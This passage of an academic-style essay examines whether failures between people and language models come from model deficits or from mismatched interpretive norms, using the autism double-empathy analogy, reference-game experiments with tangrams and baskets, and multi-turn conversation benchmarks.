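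The hardest problem is finding same-type pairs that can be compared fairly. Two people in an experiment are usually strangers with different histories, while two copies of a model have the same training and often the same prompt. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* that mixed pairs were less accurate than either same-type pair, and they suggest that the models may have succeeded together because of their shared training. A person paired with a copy of themselves might also do unusually well.

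Work on teams of artificial agents shows how narrow such success can be. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) gives the example of Hanabi, a card game in which players cooperate by giving limited hints. Programs that scored well with their training partners failed with partners trained separately. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), even two instances of one language model often made different choices when they had to coordinate without agreeing on a code first. They could have revealed the answer safely for a penalty, but they tended to choose an arbitrary signal and justify it as the one "natural" choice.

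Pairing several different models with one another, as well as with people, would be a better test. *ConventionPlay* (2026) identifies agents' conventions from a table of how well each agent scores with every other. It counts two agents as compatible if they score well together, and notes that some conventions bring much higher scores than others. If models from different developers did better together than their skills predict, while each had trouble working with people, there would be good reason to infer a difference between people and models. If each model succeeded only with copies of itself, it would have its own habits rather than ones shared across models.

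### Where models differ from autistic people

These tests would work equally well for any two groups, so finding a mismatch between people and models would not show that models resemble autistic people. The two cases differ in ways that affect the likely cause of a misunderstanding and how people should respond to it.

Models learn from human text, and developers then train them on human judgements. Models have no community of their own where different norms could have developed. This makes the deficit account more plausible than it is for autistic people, because a model that fails to pick up a common human habit has failed to learn something that was in its training material. But that material has gaps, since a memo on the web seldom comes with the conversation that led to it. Raters can also pass on their own group's idea of a good answer, so a model could learn that group's norms well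 and still misread a manager whose norms are different.

Models are also products that companies build to serve users. Autistic people don't exist to be easy for non-autistic people to understand, and nobody is entitled to judge them by whether they are. Developers can retrain or replace a model, but efforts to retrain autistic people have a bad history, which *Embracing the robotic* (Hogerhuis, 2026) describes. The psychologist Ivar Lovaas developed applied behaviour analysis to suppress autistic behaviour, and he worked with George Rekers, who used it to suppress femininity in young boys. Critics say such therapy treats a person like a machine to reprogram.

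Another difference is that a misunderstanding between two people can hurt both of them, though often not equally. If the manager sends out a memo with a section missing, she has to explain it to the director, but the model loses nothing. *I Hadn't Thought About That* (Rizvi, Bolds and colleagues, 2025) uses the term neuronormativity for treating non-autistic social behaviour as the standard, which gives non-autistic people more power to decide who communicated badly. Finally, models have no obvious counterpart to one of the better-supported findings about double empathy, that many autistic people feel more relaxed in autistic company.

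### Does the comparison demean autistic people?

Some people will object to any comparison between autistic people and machines, with good reason. *I, Misfit* (Williams, 2021) finds that the dominant stories about autism portray autistic people as robotic, and that diagnostic measures reinforce these stories by looking for monotonous speech, jerky movements and an over-logical mind. *Automating autism* (Keyes, 2020) examines research on automated autism diagnosis and coverage of Daivergent, a company that employs autistic people to label data for AI. It finds that both portray autistic people as asocial and unable to know or understand things, and so as lacking agency and personhood. Rizvi and colleagues note the irony that engineers have built robots to teach autistic people to behave more like humans.

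Bender (2024), in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of 'AI'*, puts the objection most sharply. She criticises an essay in which Blaise Agüera y Arcas likens language models to people who are both deaf and blind. He argues that if people can form concepts without sight or hearing, perhaps a model can too. Bender replies that the comparison uses disabled people's experiences to make AI seem human, and that it dehumanises disabled people by likening them, because of their disability, to something that plainly isn't human.

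Some autistic people embrace the robot as a figure. Hogerhuis describes fan fiction that reclaims it, and autistic fans of Murderbot, a fictional machine that doesn't want to become human. But people who reclaim an image for themselves don't give others permission to apply it to them.

This comparison is narrower than the one Bender attacks, since it takes from Milton only a way of explaining failed communication. The argument could also do without autism, because the accent studies separate the same two explanations. This answers much of the objection, but two risks remain. A company could use the moral force of a disability rights argument to excuse a faulty product. An autistic person can reasonably tell a doctor that the misunderstanding is mutual, but the same claim sounds much worse from a company whose assistant has just paid the wrong bill. Readers may also remember "models are like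 autistic people" and forget the qualifications.

### Cause, cost and duty

The company's excuse confuses three questions: what caused the misunderstanding, who could most easily prevent the next one, and who ought to change. Left-handed people have trouble with ordinary scissors because the scissors don't fit their hands, though neither the people nor the scissors are defective. A left-handed person could learn to cut with the right hand, but most people would still say schools should buy some left-handed scissors.

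In the memo example, the cause might be a difference in norms. For one memo, the easiest fix is for the manager to add "keep every section". If millions of users have to add the same phrase, it may take less effort overall for the developer to change the model once. But if half of those users want whole points dropped, retraining the model to keep everything would give them the opposite problem, and it might be better for the model to ask which they want. The developer also profits from the product and knows more than any user about how it behaves, which is a reason to make the developer responsible for most of the work, even when a user could fix a particular case more easily.

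Research on autism shows how easily people give one answer to all three questions. Tang, Mo and colleagues (2026) note in *NeuroWise* that most programmes still try to change autistic people, even though the double empathy problem treats misunderstanding as mutual. They tested a system that helps people practise communicating with an autistic partner and interprets what goes wrong. In this small study of 30 participants, those who used the system became less inclined to attribute difficulties to autistic deficits. As Milton would expect, those who used a basic version without this help shifted towards blaming the autistic side after difficult conversations.

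### Can a model have norms at all?

One philosophical objection is that a person and a model cannot have mismatched norms at all. Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that the norms that make words correct or incorrect exist only on the human side. The argument starts from Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and merely producing results that fit it. A machine can print correct sums without following the rule of addition, because following a rule means taking part in a practice where others can correct you and ask for your reasons. Fenoglio adds Robert Brandom's idea that speakers keep score of one another's commitments. For example, someone who says a shop is open can be asked how they know, and held responsible if it is shut.

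On this view, a model produces words, but only people assess them and answer for them, however capable the model becomes. Fenoglio counts even the conventions that models settle on among themselves as stable patterns, which become norms only if people adopt them. If so, only one set of norms would apply between a person and a model, and the model's output would either meet it or not.

The objection succeeds against a strong reading of "norm", but the mismatch account needs only a weak one. An interpretive norm can be a habit, such as taking "shorter" to mean fewer points, and a habit is enough to produce the scores in the two-readings example. The philosopher David Lewis's definition of a convention is similarly modest. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* summarises it as a self-sustaining regularity that solves a coordination problem. Danovski and Brede's simulated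 agents never hold one another to account but can still fail to understand each other. Fenoglio also describes misalignment as a mismatch between a model's outputs and people's expectations, which is close to the weak claim.

The objection doesn't support the deficit account either. If a model makes no commitments, then a wrong answer isn't strictly its mistake, and talk of its poor understanding is as loose as talk of its norms. Fenoglio does establish that agreement between models can't make a reading correct. If two copies agree that "shorter" means four lines, the manager still hasn't got what she wanted. Only a model's developers and users, not the model itself, can owe anyone a change, though Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions might alter this.

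### Is it unfair to judge models by human habits?

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue almost the reverse, that researchers too readily treat departures from human behaviour as failures. They distinguish competence, what a system can do under ideal conditions, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this distinction with a child who fails a false-belief test, like the one with Sally's marble, because she doesn't understand the wording of the question.

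Millière and Rathkopf describe two biases in how people judge language models. Mechanistic chauvinism is dismissing a model's success because it reached the answer in an unhuman way. Auxiliary oversight, which matters more here, is assuming that a failure always shows a lack of the ability under test, when something unrelated may have caused it. In one study, people beat language models at tracking grammar through deeply nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models saw only the test items. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a prompt with a few examples, they did as well as people or better, so the apparent deficit had come from missing background.

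One could reply that people are the natural yardstick, because human language use is the only clear example of the ability available and models learn from human text. Millière and Rathkopf accept people as a starting point for research, but not as the definition of competence. Their position is persuasive for arithmetic, where an unfamiliar method can still give the right sum, but less so for instructions. The right answer to "make this shorter" depends on what a particular person wanted, so human habits are part of the task. Millière and Rathkopf say that their aim is fair assessment and that they take no position on whether developers should give models human-like abilities.

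Their argument therefore addresses the cause of a failure, not the question of duty. Even on the cause, much depends on which ability is being tested. If it is editing, guessing what the manager means by "shorter" is an extra demand, and a fair tester would state the meaning. A model that then edits well already had the skill. If the ability is working out what people leave unsaid, stating the meaning gives away the answer, so a good result is no evidence of that ability. The tester has to leave the request vague and change who makes it.

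## Experiments that pair humans with humans, models with models, and humans with models

Testing the skill-only account requires a task that people and models can do in any pairing, such as the reference game, which psychologists already used. One partner, the director, knows which item in a set is the target and describes it, and the other, the matcher, has to pick it out. The items have no obvious names. Many studies use tangrams, which are figures built from a few flat shapes. The same tangram might look like an ice skater to one person and a broken chair to another.

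The game uses nearly the simplest possible instruction, "pick this one", and the experimenter knows exactly what the director meant. With the memo, only the manager could judge how far the result was from what she wanted.

When two people play repeatedly with the same items, their descriptions shrink. "The one like a person skating, with a leg stretched out behind" becomes "the skater" after a few rounds. The pair has formed a convention, a way of referring to something that works because of what the two have already said to each other. Researchers look for conventions in rising accuracy, shorter messages and lexical overlap, the extent to which two descriptions of the same item use the same words. If *A* and *B* are the sets of words in the two descriptions, a common measure is:

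overlap = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

"The ice skater leaning left" and "the ice skater" have three words in common out of five different words, so their overlap is 0.6.

### Ten figures and fifty rounds

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones and colleagues had each pair complete 50 rounds with ten tangrams, in five blocks that each used every figure once. Partners swapped roles every round, and after each pick both saw the target and the matcher's choice. The model was OpenAI's GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, which limits how much it reasons before answering. Model pairs were two copies of it. The 109 students who finished the experiment did not know whether their partner was a person or a program.

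Human pairs rose from 81% accuracy in the first block to 93% in the last. Model pairs began at 56%, jumped to 86% in the second block and reached 99% by the fourth. Mixed pairs began at 54%, about the same as model pairs, but reached only about 70% by the end.

Human pairs shortened their messages from 20 words to 6, while model pairs shortened theirs only from 58 to 56. Mixed pairs were still sending messages of about 30 words in the last block. Overlap between successive descriptions of a figure rose from about 0.23 to 0.43 in human pairs but only to 0.30 in mixed pairs. By the end, overlap in model pairs was about twice that in human pairs.

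The pairs also used different kinds of descriptions. In human pairs, 68% were analogies such as "the ice skater" and 12% were geometric, describing only shapes and positions. In model pairs, 5% were analogies, 38% were geometric and 57% combined the two. In mixed pairs, 24% were analogies.

If only skill mattered, the mixed pairs should have averaged at least the geometric mean of the same-type scores. In the last block that is:

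√(0.93 × 0.99) ≈ 0.96

The mixed pairs were at 70%, which is 26 points below this and 23 points below the worse same-type pairing. Partners swapped roles every round, so the 70% includes rounds with the human in each role.

By the last block, human pairs failed on 7% of turns, model pairs on 1%, and mixed pairs on about 30%. Lack of skill alone can't explain the mixed pairs' failure rate, even if some figures were easy only for people and others only for models. If human pairs and model pairs failed on entirely different figures, lack of skill would still make mixed pairs fail on at most 8% of turns.

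The mixed pairs also fell short of the limit in the first block, before the partners had much history, reaching 54% against a limit of 67%. The low start can't fully explain why they stayed behind, because model pairs started almost as low and recovered within ten rounds.

This may be partly because they learned less from success. In most pairings, directors reused more of a figure's previous description if it had worked than if it had failed, but Jones and colleagues found no reliable difference when a model directed a person. In some games, people proposed short labels that the model did not adopt. People also wrote longer messages to models than to other people, which would have slowed any move towards shorthand.

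### A model told to write like a person

The trouble might have been style, since 56 words about triangles are tedious to read. In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. A description that began with a "leaping dancer" and a list of triangles might end as just "leaping dancer".

The revised prompt corrected the style of the messages. In mixed pairs, they were no longer than those in human pairs, and 53% of descriptions were analogies. Accuracy improved slightly over the original prompt (p = 0.04) but remained far below that of human pairs, and overlap was also lower. Pairs of models given the same prompt were both brief and accurate, but this result deserves some caution because the researchers had refined the prompt by watching model pairs play.

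An analogy can be short because the matcher fills in the rest. "Leaping dancer" works if both partners see the dancer in the same figure. The prompt got the model to write as briefly as people do, but it could not make the model see the dancer in the same figure as a student did. Jones and colleagues conclude that partners need some shared way of interpreting the figures before they can build conventions, and that the ability to form conventions belongs to a pair, not to an individual.

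People's beliefs about their partner are a less likely explanation. Of those playing with the humanlike version, 59% thought it was human, compared with 12% for the original version and 84% for real people. Comparing the accuracy of people who thought their partner was human with that of people who didn't would be a better test.

### Twelve baskets and free conversation

Zeng and colleagues used photographs of baskets and let the partners talk. The director described twelve baskets in order, and the matcher, who also saw some extra baskets, put them into the same order. Each pair did this four times, keeping the same roles but with the baskets reshuffled. The model was GPT-5.2, with reasoning switched off to keep its replies quick. There were 89 pairs: 32 of two humans, 18 of two models, 22 in which a person directed a model, and 17 in which a model directed a person.

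| Director and matcher | Accuracy in round 1 | Average change per round | Accuracy in round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 80% | +4.0 points | Over 90% |
| Model and model | 92% | −5.3 points | 77% |
| Model and human | 85% | −15.3 points | About 40% |
| Human and model | Lowest of the four | −1.1 points (not significant) | Little changed |

The 40% is an estimate from the starting point and the average change, but it is precise enough for the skill-only test. Even if people had directed models perfectly in the fourth round, which they came nowhere near doing, the two mixed pairings would have averaged 70%, still below the 77% for two models and the geometric mean of about 83%. So an experiment that Zeng and colleagues present as evidence of a deficit also shows the pattern of a mismatch. The pattern is weak in the first round, when the mixed average was only a few points below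 the limit, and grows as the game goes on.

When people directed models, which is closest to ordinary use of an assistant, accuracy was poor and the pairs used more words and turns than any others. The human directors' descriptions of the baskets were not especially long, so much of the extra talk came from other parts of the conversation. In one sample conversation, the person adopted the word "feet" from the model and called a basket "the front facing rabbit with feet", but the model still confirmed it as the rabbit with red eyes and little feet.

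People directed by a model had a different problem, because the model sometimes described the wrong basket. In the first two rounds, one matcher had to choose between two similar baskets, asked about the band, the rings and a possible zigzag pattern, and chose correctly. In the third round, the target was the same basket, but the model described one shaped like a cat's head. In the fourth, it described yet another basket. When the matcher objected that this one was already in place, the model replied "Got it" and carried on.

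The questions in the early rounds may reflect a difference in which features stand out to people and models. The cat's head was a plain error, because the director described the wrong item and no reading of its words would have led the matcher to the right one. Zeng and colleagues also saw models make the plain error of describing baskets in the wrong order after the first round.

However, plain errors by the director should hurt a model matcher too, and two models still scored 77% in the last round. Zeng and colleagues note that the model matcher sometimes placed the right basket even when the description fitted a different one, which may explain the score. Two copies of a model might lose their place in the same way, so that their mistakes cancel out. This shared fault would affect the scores in the same way as a shared norm, and it would break the skill-only model's assumption that the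 two partners make mistakes independently.

Human matchers may have added to the decline, since some asked questions at first but gave up when the answers didn't help. Sorting the failures by whether the description fitted the target would separate the model's errors from differences in interpretation, but Zeng and colleagues have not yet analysed the repairs systematically.

The tangram results are better evidence of a mismatch because the target was marked again in each round, so the director could not lose its place in a sequence.

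### Why model pairs improved in one game and declined in the other

The two experiments differed in several ways that could affect model pairs.

| | Tangrams | Baskets |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5, low reasoning | GPT-5.2, no reasoning |
| Roles | Swapped every round | Fixed |
| Conversation | One description, then a pick | As much as the partners wanted |
| Feedback | After every pick | After every twelve baskets |
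| Partner's nature | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Accuracy of model pairs | 56% to 99% | 92% to 77% |

Disclosure can't explain the disagreement, since neither team said which partners were models and most people guessed anyway. Free conversation probably helps explain the different starting points. A matcher who could ask about a basket before placing it had less need to learn from mistakes. In the tangram task, the pair got feedback on a description only after the pick, but they got it 50 times. Swapping roles also let each partner hear how the other described the same figures.

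The decline seems to have more to do with keeping track of the order of the baskets. The order changed every round, and by the fourth round a typical pair of models had produced more than 4,000 words about baskets in other positions. More reasoning should help with this. Zeng and colleagues tried three higher reasoning settings, and the final accuracies were 92%, 92% and 100%, with no steady decline.

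They see no sign of growing common ground in these runs because accuracy didn't rise steadily. But a pair that starts at 92% or 100% has little or no room to improve. There are at most two runs for each setting, and a single basket changes a run's accuracy by eight percentage points, so the runs can't settle the question. Still, they look more like the tangram results than like the original decline.

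The teams also defined success differently. Models were wordy throughout both games. Zeng and colleagues credited a pair with a convention only if its descriptions got shorter, while Jones and colleagues accepted stable descriptions that became more accurate. Much of their disagreement over whether models "form conventions" is about how to define a convention.

Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) showed in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* that high lexical overlap alone can't establish whether partners have built up their own shared vocabulary. They compared GPT-5 pairs playing a tangram game with recordings of human pairs. They then made artificial pairs by joining a round from one conversation to a round from another in which different partners described the same figure at about the same stage. If the real partners had built up their own vocabulary, overlap should be lower in the artificial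 pairs, whose members had never spoken to each other.

Among humans, the odds that a turn contained a phrase the partners shared were almost seven times as high in real pairs as in artificial ones. Among models, about 98% of turns contained such a phrase in both real and artificial pairs, because the turns were so long and so alike. *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground* (Imai, 2025) similarly found in 150 games between models that success at the task did not indicate successful grounding.

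The overlap between GPT-5 pairs in the first experiment is therefore poor evidence of a convention. Their rise from 56% to 99% is better evidence. Shared habits alone would have worked equally well in the first block, so the models must have learned something from the game. It is less clear whether they learned about their partner or just about the figures. Swapping partners between model pairs halfway through would help to distinguish the two.

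Wang and colleagues also report that their model pairs failed more in later rounds, but these failures look like directors breaking a rule rather than a growing misunderstanding, so they don't clearly support the basket result. A wrong pick in their game only prolonged the round, whereas a session ended as soon as a director leaked the target's label. The 905 rounds contain 45 failures across 45 sessions, which suggests that each session ended with one leak.

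Both lessons are partly true, but they apply to different results. Without special prompting, models were wordy with every kind of partner, as we would expect if the model were the cause. Mixed pairs had low accuracy even where human pairs and model pairs both did well, which is much harder to attribute to one side.

### Are models one kind of partner?

Every successful model pair in these experiments consisted of two copies of the same model. Zeng and colleagues also paired GPT-5.2 with two models from other companies. With Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy fell to 50% whichever model directed. With Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy began at 25% or 33%, depending on which model directed, and ended at 8% or 63%.

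GPT-5.2 did better with a copy of itself than with other models, perhaps because they don't share its habits. But each combination had only one or two runs, and the researchers did not pair Gemini with Gemini or Claude with Claude. Without those scores, nobody can tell whether GPT-5.2 did worse with other models because of a mismatch or because the other model was bad at the game.

The card game Hanabi gives a clearer case of people's habits working with one artificial partner and failing with another. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and can give only limited hints. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) calculated how often each card played should fail if the player used only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. Human pairs failed 26 points less often, so their hints conveyed a good deal beyond their literal content.

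People also played with three programs, none of them language models. They took similar risks with all three, choosing cards that should have failed about 40% of the time on the literal evidence. Their choices failed 14% of the time with a program that chose its hints by reasoning about intent, and 34% of the time with one that ignored intent. Fukushima and colleagues can't tell from the scores alone what the players inferred, but inferring intent from a hint would help only with a partner that took intent into account when choosing hints.

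### Training models to use shorthand

If models are wordy because their training doesn't reward brevity between partners, different training should make them more concise. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) took examples from television scripts in which characters mention something at length and later refer to it more briefly. They trained two small models, Gemma and Llama, to prefer the full version for the first mention and the brief version for later ones. The models also learned to produce a marker before mentioning something again.

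The team tested models on a reference game in which the director had to describe everyday objects without naming them. Off-the-shelf models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, did not shorten their descriptions and often lengthened them. The game used only text, so trouble seeing images can't be the reason. Prompting didn't help much. After training, Gemma shortened its messages by 26% and Llama by 14%, and their accuracy rose as the game went on. People still ended with much shorter messages, about 17 characters compared with Gemma's 31.

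That human figure excludes the 35.5% of human directors whom Hua and colleagues removed because they kept changing their descriptions, perhaps having misunderstood the instructions. Those directors were wordier and less successful. Excluding them is reasonable if the goal is an example of good shorthand to copy, but the finding that humans form conventions then describes about two-thirds of the directors in the study.

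Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained a director model without any examples of human shorthand. They had the director write four descriptions of each target and a matcher model guess the target from each one. They then trained the director to prefer the shortest description that had worked over any that was longer or had failed.

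The trained director then played with people. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41% shorter while people's success rose by 16%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. By the end of the game, people also responded faster to it than to directors without this training.

Both parts of the reward, success and brevity, mattered. When a model was trained only to succeed, its messages grew 7% longer. Training only for brevity left the matcher, another model, with close to chance accuracy on photographs. This may help explain why telling GPT-5 to be brief did so little for accuracy, since the instruction made it use fewer words without showing it which ones a partner didn't need.

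The result is also evidence against a deep barrier between people and models, since shorthand that a model learned with another model worked with people. It is less clear whether the training corrected a deficit or changed a norm. The small models could already shorten their messages but had not been doing so, which is consistent with a habit, though a habit that makes a director wordy with every partner is still a weakness.

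The games were easier than those with GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, with four items to choose from instead of ten or more. Newer models have since surpassed all the models in these experiments. The models that learned shorthand played only as directors. When a user types "make this shorter", the user is the director and the model has to interpret the request. Neither training study tested whether its models had become better at understanding a person's shorthand.

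## Experiments with simulated users who reveal a task bit by bit

People often give a model instructions a little at a time. A manager might type "make this shorter", look at the result, add that the budget figures have to stay, and remember only later that the memo must fit on one page. Researchers who study such conversations usually replace the person with a program that simulates a user. The program only roughly imitates a person, but it lets researchers run thousands of conversations and score each one automatically.

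### One instruction in five pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split instructions with checkable answers into pieces that together carry the same information. One maths problem asks how long Jay needs to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. (Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.) In the split version, the user first asks, "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" The user then adds, one message at a time, that the fight is with Jay's sister, that he makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

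GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played the user. It had all the pieces of the instruction and revealed at most one per message, choosing whichever best fitted the conversation and rewording it slightly. The researchers did not tell the model being tested that more information was coming. Whenever that model offered a full answer, a program scored it, and the conversation ended when an answer was right or the pieces ran out. This scoring favors the conversations, because a model can make several attempts in them but gets only one when the whole instruction arrives at once.

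The 600 instructions covered six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling functions in other software, solving school maths problems, captioning tables, and summarising about twenty documents. Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, from Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ran each instruction ten times. On average, scores were 39% lower when the instruction came in pieces than when it came whole. o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which were trained to reason at length before answering, did no better than the rest.

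The cutting and rewording could have lost information, so the researchers also sent all the pieces in one message, as a bulleted list. Models then kept 95.1% of their full-instruction score, which leaves spreading the task over several messages as the main cause of the drop. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, performance fell even when the task was split over only two messages. These models did not get worse at translation when the user handed over a document two sentences at a time. A new sentence rarely changes the translation of earlier ones, whereas learning that snowballs melt changes the whole answer to the problem about Jay.

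### Ability and reliability

Laban and colleagues used the ten runs to split the loss in performance into two parts. They define aptitude as a model's 90th-percentile score on an instruction, roughly its score on a good run, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When instructions came in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. The same model given the same pieces typically scored about 50 points lower on a bad run than on a good one.

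A model that can't do a task should fail on its good runs too, so this result is evidence against the simplest version of the deficit account. But aptitude is a lenient measure. Four of the six tasks are pass or fail, and on those a model needs to pass only two of ten runs to score 100 for aptitude. A model that passes twice gets the same aptitude and unreliability scores as one that passes eight times.

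On bad runs, models tended to answer too early. If the user asks when Jay will be ready, a model may guess how fast he makes snowballs and how many he wants, calculate a time, and keep parts of that answer after the user gives the real numbers. Models also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and wrote long replies, which contained more assumptions.

### A second model that rewrites the request

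Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that the drop is real but blame a mismatch between how users express what they want and how models interpret it. For a transcript *C*, a possible intent *I* and a response *R*, they write:

P(*R* | *C*) = Σ P(*R* | *I*) × P(*I* | *C*), summed over all possible intents *I*

The last factor is inference, the chance that the model takes the user to mean *I*. The other is execution, the chance that it produces *R* given *I*. A model that infers the right intent 60% of the time and executes it correctly 95% of the time succeeds on 57% of tasks, not counting correct responses that follow a wrong inference. Liu and colleagues argue that execution stays stable in conversation while inference breaks down, because people are terse and express themselves in different ways. When the model is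 unsure, it falls back on what an average user would mean. They conclude that neither larger models nor better training alone can close the gap.

Their remedy is a mediator, a second model that reads the transcript and rewrites it as one complete request in the user's voice. The assistant sees only this request. They tested three models on the four pass-or-fail tasks and gave the pieces in a logical order to rule out a jumbled sequence as the problem.

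| Model | Full instruction | In pieces | In pieces, with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 48.5% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (reasoning) | 94.7% | 60.8% | 81.9% |

GPT-5.2's four full-instruction scores average about 91%, not 92.7%. With either figure, the mediator recovered a little over half of the drop in GPT-5.2's score.

### Nothing was missing by the end

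Liu and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that no amount of reasoning can restore a requirement that users leave out, because it is absent from the transcript. That is true of many real requests, including "make this shorter", but not of this test. The simulated user has supplied every piece of the task by the last message, unless the model has already answered correctly, and the bulleted-list control shows that those pieces are enough.

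Liu and colleagues say much the same later in their paper. They gave GPT-4o-mini a memory system that retrieves facts from earlier in the conversation, and its score rose only from 53.6% to 56.5%. They explain that the model usually had the facts already but failed to work out how to apply them.

They also point out that models of all sizes lose a similar share of their performance, which they put at about 60%, but in Laban and colleagues' results models kept roughly 60%. The losses are similar across models, but they would also be similar if all the models had the same weakness.

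The mediator worked from the same transcript as the assistant, plus a short list of rules. Another model had written the rules by comparing failed conversations with the matching full instructions, using five examples per task. The rules contained no facts about the new tasks. One rule was to collect numbers and details only from the user's messages, "ignoring AI responses". If a model with these rules can reconstruct the request, the transcript contained enough information and the assistant used it badly.

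Another rule is to assume that a user who hasn't approved a solution isn't satisfied with it. One could say that this rule describes how this particular user communicates, which is what a mediator would need to know under a mismatch account. But the advice to drop guesses once the user has given the real figures isn't specific to this user, because practically every user would want that.

### How the earlier conversation interferes

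Laban and colleagues found more direct evidence of a fault in the models in another test, where they ended each conversation with an extra message that restated every piece. On four tasks, GPT-4o scored 76.6% with this reminder, 59.1% without it, and 90.9% when it received all the pieces in one message with no earlier conversation. The last request was complete in both the 76.6% and the 90.9% conditions, so the 14-point difference comes from the earlier conversation. Under Liu and colleagues' formula, the transcript has no further effect on the response once the intent is clear, but this result suggests that it does.

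In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the obvious explanation for these failures, that the model's own earlier replies cause them. They replayed almost 3,000 finished conversations with every earlier reply replaced by "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last answer again. The average score for five models rose only from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores rose by 0.223 when models had to call functions in other software but fell by 0.133 when they had to write code, perhaps because earlier drafts contained useful work.

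On the pass-or-fail tasks, blanking the assistant's replies turned 51% of failures into successes and 15% of successes into failures. Some of these results would have changed on a rerun anyway, because the models' results vary even at the least random setting. Ignoring the assistant's replies therefore probably explains only part of the mediator's gain. The rest may come from gathering scattered requirements into one message.

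Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues (2026), in *SeDT*, propose that a plain transcript doesn't show a model which messages matter. They labelled the user's messages by estimated relevance, which raised scores for three older models on all three tasks they tried. This result fits better with a weakness in using long conversations than with a difference in norms.

Real conversations may depend less on their history than these tests do. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* that 36.4% of users' messages in real multi-turn conversations made sense on their own. Replacing all of a model's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often left the quality of its next answer unchanged.

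### A user who never objects

Liu and colleagues make a better case about the simulated user's behaviour. Suppose the model guesses that Jay wants 100 snowballs and gives a time. The user doesn't object, and just mentions in the next message that Jay is trying to get to 60. Liu and colleagues call such users "lazy" and suggest that the model takes the new detail as a sign that the user accepts its earlier answer.

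People draw the same inference, since a fitting next turn normally counts as evidence of understanding, so a human assistant might be misled too. Most people given a wrong answer would say "no" or "that's not right", so the simulated user, rather than the model, departs from human norms here.

Laban and colleagues think their simulation, if anything, understates the problem, because real users also get frustrated, misunderstand terms and never give some of the details. They may be right about users in general, but their argument doesn't address the narrower point about silence.

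A passive user makes a wrong guess harder to notice, but the model is still responsible for making the guess and keeping it. If the model guesses a target of 100 and the user later gives 60, the model should redo the sum, as a careful listener would, even if the user doesn't complain.

No people take part in these conversations, so comparing all four pairings of people and models can't show whether a mismatch causes the failures. Models fail here with another model as the user, which the mismatch account wouldn't predict if all models shared the same norms. But this is weak evidence against the account, because the researchers' script determined most of what that user did. A more informative experiment would have people play the assistant, with the same pieces of the task and the same lack of feedback. If they did well, the models would be mainly at fault. If they also stuck to early guesses,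 much of the 39% drop in performance would come from how the simulated user behaves.

### Training the loss away

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) provide evidence in *Found in Conversation* that training alone can close the gap. They first trained five small models to wait or ask when details were missing. They then trained each model to answer at the end of a conversation as it would have if all the pieces had come in one message. Each model was its own teacher, so it didn't learn better maths from a stronger one.

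This training recovered between 75% and 100% of the loss on maths problems. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 44.7% to 71.7%, about the same as the 71.5% it had originally scored on the bulleted lists. The first stage alone raised it only to 55.6%, so learning to wait accounted for less than half of the improvement. Instructing the untrained models to wait for all the details helped little and sometimes did harm.

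Chen and colleagues call the gap behavioural because the models could already solve the problems. A milder version of the mismatch account could still be true, because the models were trained and tested on the same style of conversation and may have learned the simulated user's habits. In a preliminary check, however, one trained model did about as well with a user who gave false values and corrected them later, which suggests that it had learned something more general.

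### Users who change their minds

People also correct themselves and move on to related tasks. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) built conversations backwards from existing test problems, so that the final request always had a known answer. Before making that request, the simulated user revealed two details, corrected two others and switched tasks twice. They tested nine models: GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5, Kimi K2.6 and Mistral Large 3.

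GPT-5.5 fell from 99% to 80.5% on maths, from 80% to 71% on database queries, from 65% to 57% on searching for hard-to-find facts, and from 86% to 80% on repairing software. Three other models scored zero on software repair, at least some of them because they used up their allowed tool calls, not because they misunderstood the user.

The effect of a change depended on its type and on the task. When the simulated user revealed two details, GPT-5.5's score fell by only 3 points on maths but by 19 on search. When the user switched tasks twice, it fell by more than 11 points on maths but by only 3 on search. Length alone did not lower GPT-5.1's maths accuracy, which stayed at about 87% when the researchers lengthened the conversations by repeating messages. It fell to 82% when they added more changes instead.

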